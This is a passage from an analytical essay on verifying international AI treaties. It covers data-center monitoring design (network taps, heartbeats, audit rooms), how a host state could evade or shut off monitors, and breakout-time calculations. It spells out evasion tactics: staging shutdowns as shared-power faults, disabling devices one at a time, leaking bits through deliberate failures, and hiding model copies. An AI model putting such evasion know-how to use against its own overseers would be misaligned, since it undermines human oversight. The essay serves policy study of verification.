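However, the total combines two different failures. In the 0.1% of cases where every layer misses the cheating, the inspector wrongly reports that the state is complying. After a shutdown, the inspector at least knows that it can no longer monitor the site. Ownership helps protect against the first failure, which is arguably worse because nobody responds to it.

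The calculation also treats a shutdown as a random event, equally likely at any time. But the host chooses when to shut the equipment down, and will probably do it when it has something to hide. The chance of a shutdown could then be far above 5% in the months when monitoring matters most.

A host can also block some of the layers that rely on people. It can forbid its engineers to meet inspectors as easily as it can refuse a visa. Intelligence work depends least on the host's permission. Baker and colleagues note that a state may be able to do it alone, but they consider its effectiveness unclear.

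### What does silence prove?

A host may prefer a shutdown that looks like an accident. The inspector would still notice that the device had stopped sending data, but other governments might not penalize the host unless they believed it had caused the shutdown on purpose.

How strongly silence points to intent depends on how often the equipment fails innocently. Let *s* be the chance that the host deliberately shuts off the monitoring in a given month, and *f* the chance that the same devices all fail by accident. When they are all silent, the probability that the host did it is roughly

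*s* ÷ (*s* + *f*).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that *s* is 0.5% and that any one device has a 2% chance of failing innocently in a month. If a site has one device and it goes silent, the probability that the silence was deliberate is 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 20%.

The chance that three devices with separate power supplies all fail by accident in the same month is 0.0008%. If all three stop reporting, the probability that someone disabled them deliberately is over 99%.

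The same three devices could instead share a single feeder, a supply cable that the host controls. If the feeder fails innocently in 1% of months, the probability of intent when all three devices go silent is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 33%. Adding more devices to the feeder would not change that probability, since one fault would silence them all. The host could therefore cut power to every device on the feeder and plausibly blame a fault.

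The result also depends on how much a government trusted the host beforehand. The table repeats the calculation for a friendly government that puts the monthly chance of a deliberate shutdown at 0.05% and a suspicious one that puts it at 5%.

| What has gone silent | Friendly government (0.05%) | Middle case (0.5%) | Suspicious government (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device | 2% | 20% | 72% |
| Three devices on one host feeder | 5% | 33% | 84% |
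| Three devices on separate power | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If monitoring equipment on a shared feeder stopped transmitting, the two governments would draw opposite conclusions, each reasoning correctly from its own assumptions. They would agree if the equipment had separate power, which matters a great deal when a response needs the support of many governments, as sanctions usually do.

Making the failures fully independent is hard, though, because a storm, a faulty software update or a broken network link could silence all three devices even if each had its own power. If such an event happened in just 0.1% of months, the middle case would fall from over 99% to about 83%.

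A patient host could also disable one device at a time, so that each failure looked ordinary. The inspector would then have to look at the pattern of failures. Three devices that each fail in 2% of months should together produce fewer than one failure a year on average. The chance of four or more in a year is only about 0.6%, so a fourth would be hard to explain as bad luck.

### Heartbeats and false alarms

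An inspector can infer from a sensor's silence that it has stopped working only if it was due to send a message. Some of the sensors in Cankaya's design monitor the servers for suspicious radio or acoustic signals and, to protect the host's secrets, send the inspector only alarms. If one of these sensors lost power, it would look the same to the inspector as a working sensor that had detected nothing suspicious.

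The usual solution is a heartbeat, a signed message that a device sends at fixed intervals. A missing message raises an alarm. Each message needs a running number or something similar, so that the host cannot disconnect the device and replay old messages. The stream of hashes from Cankaya's taps would serve much the same purpose. Cankaya also suggests having the taps sign a running summary of their earlier hashes. If the host dropped a few hashes on the way to the inspector, the next summary to arrive would reveal the gap.

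The inspector has to decide how many missed messages should raise the alarm. Suppose a device sends one message an hour and 1% are lost by chance. If a single missing message raised the alarm, the inspector would get about seven false alarms a month from each device. Waiting for three missing messages in a row would reduce that to less than one a century, and the inspector would still learn of a real shutdown within about three hours.

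That calculation assumes that messages go missing independently. A damaged cable can block hundreds in a row, so waiting for a few more missed messages before raising an alarm would not prevent a false one. If each of 1,000 devices failed in 2% of months, an inspector would have to deal with about 20 real but innocent outages every month.

The IAEA faces a similar choice in its nuclear accounting. According to its glossary, it sets the probability of a false alarm in advance, generally at a low level such as 1%, to limit how many false discrepancies it must investigate. An AI agreement could set a threshold for outages in the same way. On the figures above, opening an inquiry after four outages among three devices in a year would wrongly single out about six sites in a thousand.

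A heartbeat shows only that the device has power and a working connection. A camera facing a wall can send one on time.

Heartbeats also pose a risk to confidentiality. Cankaya warns that a malicious device could leak one bit each time it failed on purpose. A device that chose every hour whether to send its heartbeat could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 11 days. Cankaya therefore wants the inspector and the host to agree on a maximum fault rate, above which they would investigate. The limit would serve both sides, because each suspects the other of causing the failures.

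### Agreeing on an inquiry in advance

Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling cheating from malfunction the attribution problem. A mismatched hash might mean that the host cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the checking software misjudged an unusual case. Deterrence weakens if the host can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the inspector treats every fault as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

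Accidental faults are rare in any one device but not in a large data center. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to 30 memory errors per billion hours of device operation. At the highest rate, 100,000 devices would produce about two errors a month.

Aumann and Lindell require their cryptographic protocols to be "detection accurate", meaning that the chance of accusing an honest party is negligible. Otherwise, they argue, a party that was caught could blame an anomaly in the protocol. They also require all the honest parties to agree on who cheated, because the parties could not punish anyone if they disagreed. Cryptography can meet these conditions for messages that the parties exchange, but not for a camera that has stopped working in someone else's building. The IAEA, for example, still doesn't know how the recording unit at Karaj was lost.

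An agreement therefore needs a procedure for investigating such cases, which the parties need to settle before the first dispute. Cankaya wants one that demands more disclosure at each step and always ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. The system would also need testing beforehand so that both sides know what its typical false alarms look like. Cankaya leaves open what the investigation would involve, treating it as partly a political question.

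Baker and colleagues write that an inspector could begin by asking for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, and then concentrate its checks on the suspect site. If that didn't settle the matter, it could ask to use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the host switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. Governments could also impose partial penalties for ambiguous cases, so that a host could not gain much from a series of them.

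All but the penalties depend on the host's cooperation, and a host that has just cut the power can also keep the investigators out. The IAEA has a similar procedure, the special inspection, which it can request when a state's information is inadequate. According to the glossary, the two sides must consult at once, and the agency may then get access to additional places "in agreement with the State".

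Delay also helps a guilty host, because some of the evidence would disappear quickly. An investigator would want to know whether the AI chips and the neighbouring buildings lost power at the same time as the monitors, but anyone can reset a circuit breaker in seconds.

But the host's response to a request for access is also evidence. In the example of three devices on one feeder, the probability of intent was 33% based on silence alone. If we again assume that half of guilty hosts and 5% of honest ones refuse access, a refusal would raise that probability to 83%, while prompt access would lower it to 21% even before the investigators found anything. The agreement has to set a deadline for this to work, because otherwise a host can delay for months without refusing.

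### Is certain detection enough?

One could object that verification has succeeded once it detects a shutdown, because its purpose is to inform governments of what a host is doing, and they decide how to respond. Baker and colleagues themselves define verification as detecting violations and treat penalties as a separate matter, just as the IAEA reports non-compliance and leaves enforcement to states. On this view, the equipment has worked if the inspector notices an open shutdown within hours, and if no government reacts, the fault lies with the governments.

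This is a fair way to divide responsibility, because nobody should judge a network tap by whether the Security Council imposes sanctions. Forcing a host to break its promises openly is also an achievement, because a secret violation can continue for years without any response.

The objection assumes, however, that the inspector can tell governments what they need to know. When three monitors on the host's power feeder go silent, the inspector can report only that they have stopped, and on the figures above the cause is twice as likely to be accidental as deliberate. Whether it can say more depends partly on verification choices made when the equipment was installed, such as where the power comes from and how quickly records leave the site.

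Governments also need information after they learn that a host has disabled monitoring equipment. How strongly they should respond depends on what the host is doing unmonitored, which the equipment no longer records. The IAEA knew about Iran's order to remove 27 cameras on the day Iran issued it, but more than four years later it still cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has.

Finally, a warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Breakout time is how long a host needs, after it openly drops its limits, to gain what the agreement was meant to prevent. If breakout takes two months and governments need three to agree on a response and carry it out, they will be too late to stop the host even if they learn of the shutdown within the hour.

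## What would the host still control at a monitored AI data center?

Cankaya's working paper for MIRI is the most detailed plan so far for monitoring an AI data center whose owner and inspector distrust each other. Even under this plan, the host would supply nearly everything the monitoring equipment needs, including electricity, cooling, cables and the building.

The plan calls for equipment that fits existing data centers, can be installed within weeks or months, and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. No confidential data may leave the building, even in encrypted form. This rule protects the host's secrets, but it also keeps most of the evidence where the host can reach it.

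### One request, from the tap to the audit

Suppose a customer asks an AI model to summarise a contract. The request travels over the internet to the data center, where the host's gateway usually decrypts it and passes it to a group of AI chips. The summary goes back the same way.

A network tap sits on the cable between the chips and the outside world. A customer's request passes through the tap along with other customers' traffic, file transfers and maintenance commands. The tap divides this stream into groups of data packets and computes a hash of each group without interpreting the contents. The inspector relies on the tap, but the host supplies the cable, the power and the cooled hall that houses it.

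A large site would need many taps. Cankaya suggests monitoring the chips that answer requests in units as small as a few hundred chips. At 400 chips per unit, a site with 200,000 chips would have 500 units to tap, all in halls run by the host's technicians.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design in which the cluster's traffic passes through the monitoring device on its way in and out. A host that cut power to the device would also disconnect its own customers, at least until it rerouted the cables.

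The tap sends the hashes over an optical fiber that gives both sides the same signal. It sends no timestamps, so each side records when each hash arrives. The fiber runs through the host's building and probably some way across its territory.

The host keeps the traffic itself, in readable form. It must store all the traffic, or be able to regenerate it exactly, for as long as the agreement requires, because the inspector may later ask about any part. The host also writes a manifest, an index showing which hashes cover which requests and files. It can give the inspector a version with general labels, such as "answer to a prompt", but it keeps the detailed version on site. If the host stopped cooperating, the inspector would lose access to the manifest as well as the data.

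Months later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, including one that covers the contract summary. It sends its choice over a one-way link to an audit room inside the host's data center. The host supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries and whatever else the audit needs to repeat the calculation. That includes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model), the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chips were processing together.

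In the audit room, the host, the inspector and a third party each have a small cluster of computers that they trust. The room's only outside connections are the controlled links, and the equipment may fill as few as three server racks. Each cluster rebuilds the request from the raw traffic, checks it against the hash and re-runs the model to see whether it produces the same summary. It then applies the agreed rules, such as checking that the model was on an approved list.

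Re-running a large model takes powerful chips, which the inspector may not trust either. Cankaya proposes giving those chips the question but withholding the answer the host claims to have produced, so they can match it only by running the model.

Two runs of the same calculation can also differ slightly even when the host is honest, because rounding on AI chips depends on the order in which they add numbers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a program for ordinary processors that reproduces every rounding decision of the original hardware and software, so that a host could no longer blame rounding for a mismatch.

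The three clusters must agree before any result leaves the room. If they find no problem, the result may consist only of the hashes that the inspector asked about. This protects the host's secrets, but it also lets the host block a result by switching off its own cluster, though the inspector would notice that the result was missing.

Finally, the host can refuse entry to guards and inspectors and cut the power to cameras. Cankaya's design depends on cameras, sensors or guards to continuously watch who enters the data center, which devices they touch, and the taps' cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), which examines how to stop data from leaving by any route except the monitored cables, also relies on guards, cameras and unannounced inspections.

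All this would make secret cheating very difficult. The host would have to forge the output of the inspector's monitors, and perhaps a third party's at the same time, well enough to pass later audits that use newer software. To end the monitoring openly, the host would only have to stop the monitors from reporting.

### What the design leaves open

Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and invites experts to correct it. Its open questions include how to install the taps and the audit room securely and how to supply both with power.

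The host would probably control the audit room's power supply and be able to switch it off. The inspector would like a supply that the host cannot switch off, but power cables can also carry data. Some of the computers in the room belong to a rival and work on the host's model weights and customers' data, and Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter there. The host would therefore be wary of any cable running from the room to a supply it didn't control, and would probably insist on providing the electricity itself, through a filter.

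The draft leaves open where the inspector's end of the link should be. It could be at a stand-in for the inspector in or near the data center. Guards could watch the whole length of such a short link, but the records would stay in the host's physical custody, as the IAEA's memory cards did in Iran. If the link ended abroad, the host could not seize the records once they arrived, but it could cut the cable anywhere on its territory.

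The inspector could ask for both, and the host would have little reason to refuse, because hashes don't reveal the content of the traffic. Camera images from a sensitive plant may reveal secrets, so the inspector has a better case for sending hashes abroad immediately than the IAEA has for sending its pictures.

Cankaya also hasn't decided how many audit rooms there should be. With one in every data center, sensitive data would never have to leave the data center, but each room would be another place where secrets could leak. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but the host would have to move its data to them securely. The number of rooms matters little in an open shutdown, because a government that can close one room on its territory can also close the others.

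The draft's fallback would replace the audit room with zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data in it. One existing system takes 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya estimates that at that speed, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests had broken the rules.

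The method would keep the inspector's computers away from the host's secrets and remove the problem of powering them. But the host would have to run the proofs on its own chips, and it could stop doing so.

### Which of the six layers survive?

Baker and colleagues describe three technical layers, which depend on the host's building in different ways, and three layers that rely on people, which depend on it much less. The table shows the effect of three orders a host could give while keeping its AI chips running. It also includes satellite imagery, which they treat as a supplement because it cannot verify compliance alone.

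| Source of evidence | Host cuts the monitors' power | Host cuts the monitoring link | Host bars inspectors | What it could still reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Keep working, since the chips need power to compute | Keep making records, which stay on site | Keep working, but nobody can check for tampering | What the chips did, if the host hands over the records |
| Network taps | Stop | Keep hashing, but the hashes stay on site | Keep reporting, but inspectors cannot check them | Traffic before the shutdown, if the host supplies the data |
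| Analog sensors | Stop | Keep measuring, but the readings stay on site | Keep reporting, but inspectors cannot check them | Power use and similar readings before the shutdown |
| Whistleblowers | Unaffected | Unaffected | Harder to reach and protect | What staff have seen or been told to do |
| Interviews | Unaffected | Unaffected | Stop | Only what staff said earlier |
| National intelligence | Unaffected | Unaffected | Mostly unaffected | Potentially anything, but hard to prove to others |
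| Satellite imagery | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Construction and perhaps signs of operation, but not what the chips compute |

Cutting the monitors' power stops two of the six layers, and cutting the link stops three from reporting. Barring inspectors has the widest effect, because it ends the interviews, makes whistleblowing harder and leaves nobody to check the three technical layers for tampering. Only national intelligence continues much as before. A government could give all three orders within an hour, which is the common-mode failure that dominated the calculation in the previous section.

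The features built into the chips are the hardest for the host to switch off. In Baker and colleagues' design, a chip runs only approved system software and signs certificates showing which code and data produced a result. The host cannot cut power to these features without shutting down the chips. But the certificates are useful only if they reach the inspector, and somebody has to inspect a random sample of the chips unless they can resist tampering.

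Whistleblowers don't need the host's power or network, and a large AI project has many people who might talk. Baker and colleagues counted 85 core contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4, 222 by Meta for Llama 3 and 712 by Google DeepMind for Gemini. Their whistleblower programme includes regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, so that an employer cannot easily silence anyone, but the host would end those meetings by barring the inspectors. The host could also restrict the work to a small group under surveillance, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people such projects need.

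The layers are "largely independent" mainly when cheating is secret, partly because any attempt to defeat the chips, taps or sensors would involve people who might report it. Baker and colleagues point out that even a change to a chip's design normally needs several levels of approval. The human layers therefore protect the technical ones and add their own evidence.

Even against secret cheating, the sensors are weaker on their own than the six-layer scheme suggests. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the electricity an Nvidia A100 chip used for different kinds of work. They concluded that power readings alone put only a loose limit on how much computing a chip has done. The limit became much tighter when they assumed that the inspector could also re-run the declared work under known conditions. They studied only power use, so other sensors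 may add something.

This finding makes the audit computers more important. Both taps and sensors need trusted computers to compare the evidence with the host's declarations, so a host could weaken both layers by refusing to supply the data, without touching a tap or a sensor. Baker and colleagues allow for these computers to be outside the host's data center. The host then couldn't shut them off by cutting the data center's power, but it would still have to send them the data.

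After a complete shutdown, other governments would have to rely mainly on intelligence, which is the hardest evidence for them to check. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller states could trust the United States and China to watch each other, because each has an interest in catching the other. But each would also have reason to accuse the other, and a government that doubted the accusation might not support penalties.

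Satellite images are easier to share. Governments could use them to see whether the host was adding buildings or cooling equipment, and infrared images might show whether the site was giving off heat. As with Iran's heavy water plant, governments would see that the site was running but not what it produced.

### How a data center differs from a nuclear plant

Cameras and seals work well in a store of spent nuclear fuel because containers there can stay closed for months, and opening one requires an explanation. A large data center, by contrast, needs constant repairs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 AI chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day, or one every 15 minutes. They extrapolate from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days. The estimate is rough, partly because they found no comparable figures for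 chips that answer customers' requests.

At that rate, a site would have about 8,600 failures in 90 days, the usual interval between service visits to the IAEA's unattended equipment. If a technician had to open a sealed cabinet for only one failure in ten, the inspectors would return to find more than 860 broken seals, too many to investigate each one as a possible violation. The host's technicians would also have good reason to work near the monitoring equipment every day, so if a cable came loose, the inspectors would struggle to tell whether someone had pulled it out on purpose.

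This is why Cankaya's design needs a continuous watch, more like the American post at Votkinsk, where inspectors lived at the factory gate, than a camera in a storage hall. For the same reason, barring inspectors would weaken the monitoring sooner. A battery-powered camera can record a closed nuclear store for about three months without a visit, but at the data center the host's technicians would be handling failed hardware within the hour, with only the remaining cameras to record what they did.

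The host also has more to fear from monitoring equipment at an AI data center than at a nuclear site. Anyone who copies a trained AI model's weights has the model, whereas pictures of a uranium store may be sensitive but don't give anyone the uranium. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the inspector is a rival government that works with all its companies to steal the host's weights, code and training data.

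If a host suspected that a tap was leaking its best model, it would be safest to disconnect the tap immediately and investigate afterwards. An honest host might do that, but a dishonest one could give the same reason for disconnecting. Iran made a comparable claim when it said it was investigating whether saboteurs had used the IAEA's cameras at Karaj. As with refused inspections, a disconnection is weaker evidence of cheating the more often honest hosts disconnect the equipment too.

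Such alarms should be rarer under Cankaya's design, because the host can check everything a tap sends out. Iran could not do this with the sealed cameras at Karaj.

A shutdown at an AI data center should do less harm than the removals in Iran in one respect, because the hashes would leave the building continuously, whereas much of what the IAEA's cameras recorded never left Iran. If the host kept its stored traffic and later returned to the agreement, the inspector could audit everything up to the moment the hashes stopped. The period after that would be harder to reconstruct, because inspectors can measure a stock of uranium again when they return but can't tell what a chip has computed by looking at it.

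### What exists in late 2026

Much of the technology is already in commercial use. Stock exchanges, telephone companies and armed forces routinely tap network traffic. Cankaya cites the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices to capture and timestamp traffic on its network in Frankfurt. These organisations trust their suppliers, but an AI agreement would need versions that two rival governments could both accept. Researchers are still working on most of the parts for those versions.

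The network tap is among the most developed monitoring devices. Cankaya and colleagues published a full design in June 2026, but had tested it only in a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They point to existing hardware that filters traffic at the higher speed, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

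One component of the tap strips network packets of details that could hide a message. The most advanced version that Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed commercial switch. An agreement between rivals would probably need a version with its functions fixed in the circuitry, to make it harder to attack. Nobody had built one when Cankaya wrote the working paper.

Taps on the faster links between groups of chips are less developed. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists as unresolved whether the light signal stays strong enough after a splitter divides it, and whether manufacturers could make enough secure taps in time. Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration at a site that only answers requests, where the taps have less traffic to handle.

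The program that reproduces chips' rounding is a proof of concept. Cankaya has demonstrated it on Qwen3 4B, a model with about four billion weights, small by current standards. He has not yet made the program efficient, but a slow version may be good enough for an audit that checks only a small sample. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is working on network taps and has run first experiments on verifiably wiping a computer's memory.

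Chip features are already on the market in a limited form. Nvidia's H100 chip has a protected mode that can shield code and data even from the hardware's owner. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used features of this kind to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with two willing partners, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility review, concludes that the protected modes of AI chips need more research and development before governments could rely on them for verification. If existing chips turned out to be too insecure, they might need replacing, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion.

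The sensor layer also lacks field tests. Kimpson and colleagues took their readings mainly from the chip's built-in energy counter, whereas an inspector would use a separate meter outside the chip. They leave tests with such meters and on multi-chip systems to future work.

Few people work on any of this. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 researchers and representatives of companies and non-profits largely agreed on a first version to build. But the development of demonstrations is "in its infant stages", Cankaya writes, held back by a lack of people and money. Cankaya also found almost nobody in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. This is a practical obstacle to an agreement between the United States and China, because the design requires each side to bring computers it trusts, and Chinese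 engineers would need time to build and test theirs.

Governments that wanted an agreement sooner could use inspectors in place of some of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, but that physical access could often substitute for them. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none were removed. An early agreement would therefore depend even more than Cankaya's finished system on the host to issue visas, provide escorts and let inspectors in, and the host could end it by the means that Iran and North Korea have already used.

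## What could a host do with AI chips once the monitors are off?

A host that shuts inspectors out of an AI data center still has the chips, the building and the electricity. The danger depends on breakout time, which is how long the host would need to gain what the agreement was meant to prevent. For AI, Scher and colleagues measure breakout time from a group's first attempt to create a superintelligence until it succeeds.

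An alarm comes early enough only if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds an economic model around this condition. Two rival countries agree to pause AI development when one is six months ahead. If the trailing country secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, because it learns less from the leader's work as the gap closes. But Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause and double their computing power every six months, so the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. An inspector that took ten months to notice a breach would therefore detect it before the trailing country caught up if the breach began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

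Gan's figures are illustrative, and the model covers secret breaches. Detecting an open shutdown takes hours at most, so governments have almost all of the breakout time to respond.

### Iran's breakout time

For uranium enrichment, breakout time usually means the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Colin Kahl, then a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that this would take Iran about 12 days, compared with about 12 months in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear deal. In June 2025, days before the first Israeli attacks, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it would take as little as two to three days. Building a working weapon from the uranium would have taken longer.

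Breakout time fell mainly because Iran installed better centrifuges and stockpiled uranium enriched to 60%, which has already undergone most of the enrichment needed for a weapon. Experts need to know how much uranium and how many centrifuges a state has to calculate its breakout time. The IAEA can no longer supply either figure, so outside experts cannot confidently estimate how much warning the world would get.

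With AI chips, inspectors would at least know how many the host had on the day it shut them out.

### How fast the chips would pass the limits

The size of a training run is the number of operations, such as single additions or multiplications, that the chips perform. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They would limit further training of a model that existed before the treaty to 10²³ operations. Any run above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

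Nvidia's H100 chip, which the draft uses as its yardstick, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that a training run uses 40% of their capacity. A site with 100,000 of them would then perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

It would pass the draft's training limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours.

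Larger sites already exist, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the largest now draw nearly a gigawatt of electricity. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a gigawatt could run about 700,000 of them. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so a site that uses them could probably do more than 700,000 H100s could.

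The table also includes two models for comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to Scher and colleagues. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4, also released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. The leading models of late 2026 probably took more.

| Size of run, in operations | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 700,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
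| 10²² (draft's approval threshold) | 42 minutes | 4 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 10²³ (draft's limit for existing models) | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 10²⁴ (draft's limit for new models) | 3 days | 7 hours | 1 hour |
| 5 × 10²⁴ (gpt-oss-120B) | 14 days | 35 hours | 5 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 289 days | 29 days | 4 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 4 years | 145 days | 21 days |

In 2022, Grossi gave Iran three to four weeks to let the cameras back before the damage became severe. In a gap of that length, 100,000 chips could perform 7 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, at least 70 times the draft's limit. Ten thousand chips could perform 7 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, enough to train a model like gpt-oss-120B but far too little for Grok 4. A gigawatt site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in that time.

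A host could pass the limit without achieving breakout. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they would expect a model to be dangerous, and some models from 2025 already exceed it. They say nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. Seven hours is therefore the time a host would need to break the rule. Building a superintelligence could take much longer, and how much longer can't be calculated from a count of operations.

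This uncertainty affects how much a host could expect to gain by breaking out first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if verification is close to real time, a surprise breach benefits a host only if it can gain a decisive advantage extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. A host could certainly exceed a training limit in that time but would be unlikely to finish a new leading model. But this argument depends on other governments responding almost as soon as they hear the alarm.

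### What the sums leave out

Besides having chips, a host that wants to train a model has to collect and clean data, write and test code, and try out ideas in smaller runs. Some large runs fail and have to restart from an earlier point, and a new model usually needs further training before it is useful. The host might also have to rewire the site, because the draft lets inspectors restrict the speed of the links between chips, and training needs much faster links than answering users' requests. Replacing thousands of cables could take longer than the seven hours of computing.

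But the host chooses when to shut off the monitors. It can prepare the data and code while they are still running, test parts of the work on small groups of chips that the agreement leaves unmonitored, and order the cables in advance. A well-prepared host would lose less time to these steps than a company starting a new project.

A host that switched off the monitors at an existing site would also have no data center to build, so it would skip the slowest part. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites Epoch AI's figures that the fastest large AI data center so far took about four months to build and that the fastest planned at gigawatt scale would take 12 months. Finke uses these figures to recommend four months' notice for leaving an agreement, so that members could keep ahead of an outside state that had just obtained chips and started to build.

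As training methods improve, the same number of operations becomes more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. For this reason, their proposed treaty would restrict research into such methods.

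The biggest omission is that a host may not need to train anything. It could immediately use a model it already has for a forbidden purpose, such as designing a more capable successor.

A site with 100,000 chips could run roughly a million copies of an AI model at once. This estimate assumes that the model uses 100 billion weights for each fragment of text it writes, at two operations per weight, and that the chips run at 10% of capacity, since writing text uses them less efficiently than training does. The site could then produce 50 million fragments a second, enough for a million copies each writing 50 fragments a second.

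In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence in this way. Models have since become far more capable, so that judgement is less reassuring now. They also warned that the longer AI progress continued before an agreement, the harder it would be to monitor how models were used.

### What inspectors could recover

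Returning inspectors could start by counting the chips. The draft requires each state to keep a register of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and to update it at least every 90 days. A host could not explain a missing chip by saying it had broken and been thrown away, because broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction.

Inspectors could also check the host's pre-shutdown records against the hashes they already held. Cankaya writes that the evidence his system captures can link each model run to the hardware used and the time it happened.

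No such link would exist for the gap itself. The host could hand over a log showing that its chips had only answered customers' questions, and inspectors could re-run some of the work and get the same answers. This would prove that the calculations were correct but not that the chips did them during the gap, because the host could have written the log afterwards.

Inspectors could still calculate the most computing the host could have done. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data center records what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) remain unexplained for a forbidden run. On the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours. In three weeks, 100,000 chips provide about 50 million chip-hours, so the host would have to account for more than 98% of them to rule out even one forbidden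 run.

Even a short outage would be a problem, whether the host caused it or a cable failed. If a site with 100,000 chips lost its monitors for one day, inspectors could not account for 2.4 million chip-hours, enough for three runs above the limit.

Infrared images would help only if they showed that the building had stayed cold throughout the gap in monitoring, because the chips were then probably off. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computing without cooperation. Interviews with staff might reveal more, if the host allowed them.

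A model trained during the gap would also be very hard to find. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The host could delete the model in front of the inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere.

The host would need chips to run the copy, and restored monitoring would make that harder at declared sites. But the draft allows groups of up to 16 H100s to operate unmonitored. Scher and colleagues put the combined memory of 16 H100s at 1,280 gigabytes, enough to hold the trillion-weight model. Sixteen chips could run only a few copies, far fewer than the million in the earlier example, but the host would have kept the model, the main product of its violation.

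Uranium is easier to check after a gap in monitoring. If Iran let inspectors in, they could weigh its uranium, measure the enrichment and compare the results with the estimate for 13 June 2025. A shortfall would suggest some was missing, and higher enrichment would show that Iran had processed it further. But the inspectors would first have to find the uranium. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency asked to visit and check the stock, but Iran refused.

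Chips are more like centrifuges in this respect. When inspectors return, they can count both, but the count doesn't show what the machines produced in the meantime. A centrifuge at least leaves behind enriched uranium, which the host must store somewhere and cannot copy.

### Would governments have time to respond?

In the past cases, restoring monitoring took about three weeks at best. Iraq barred American inspectors in 1997, and the Security Council condemned it two weeks later. In those two weeks, a site with 100,000 AI chips could have performed almost 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Iran removed inspectors' cameras in 2022 and took 11 months to allow some of them back. In that time, the same site could have completed two training runs the size of Grok 4's.

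Governments might move faster if they knew that days mattered. Scher and colleagues try to ensure this in their draft by giving an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. They hope these deadlines will persuade other states to wait for a ruling before attacking. But a host with 100,000 chips could pass the training limit five times over before its acknowledgement was due, and 17 times over before its explanation was due.

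How much time governments need also depends on how they want to respond. In Gan's model, a country that discovers a breach restarts its own AI programme. It could do this quickly if its chips were still in place, and the threat of this might deter the host. Scher and colleagues believe restarting would make things worse, because a superintelligence built by anyone under present conditions would threaten everyone. In their view, governments would need to stop the host through sanctions or ultimately by force, and agreeing to do so could take much longer.

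### The dispute over leaving chips in service

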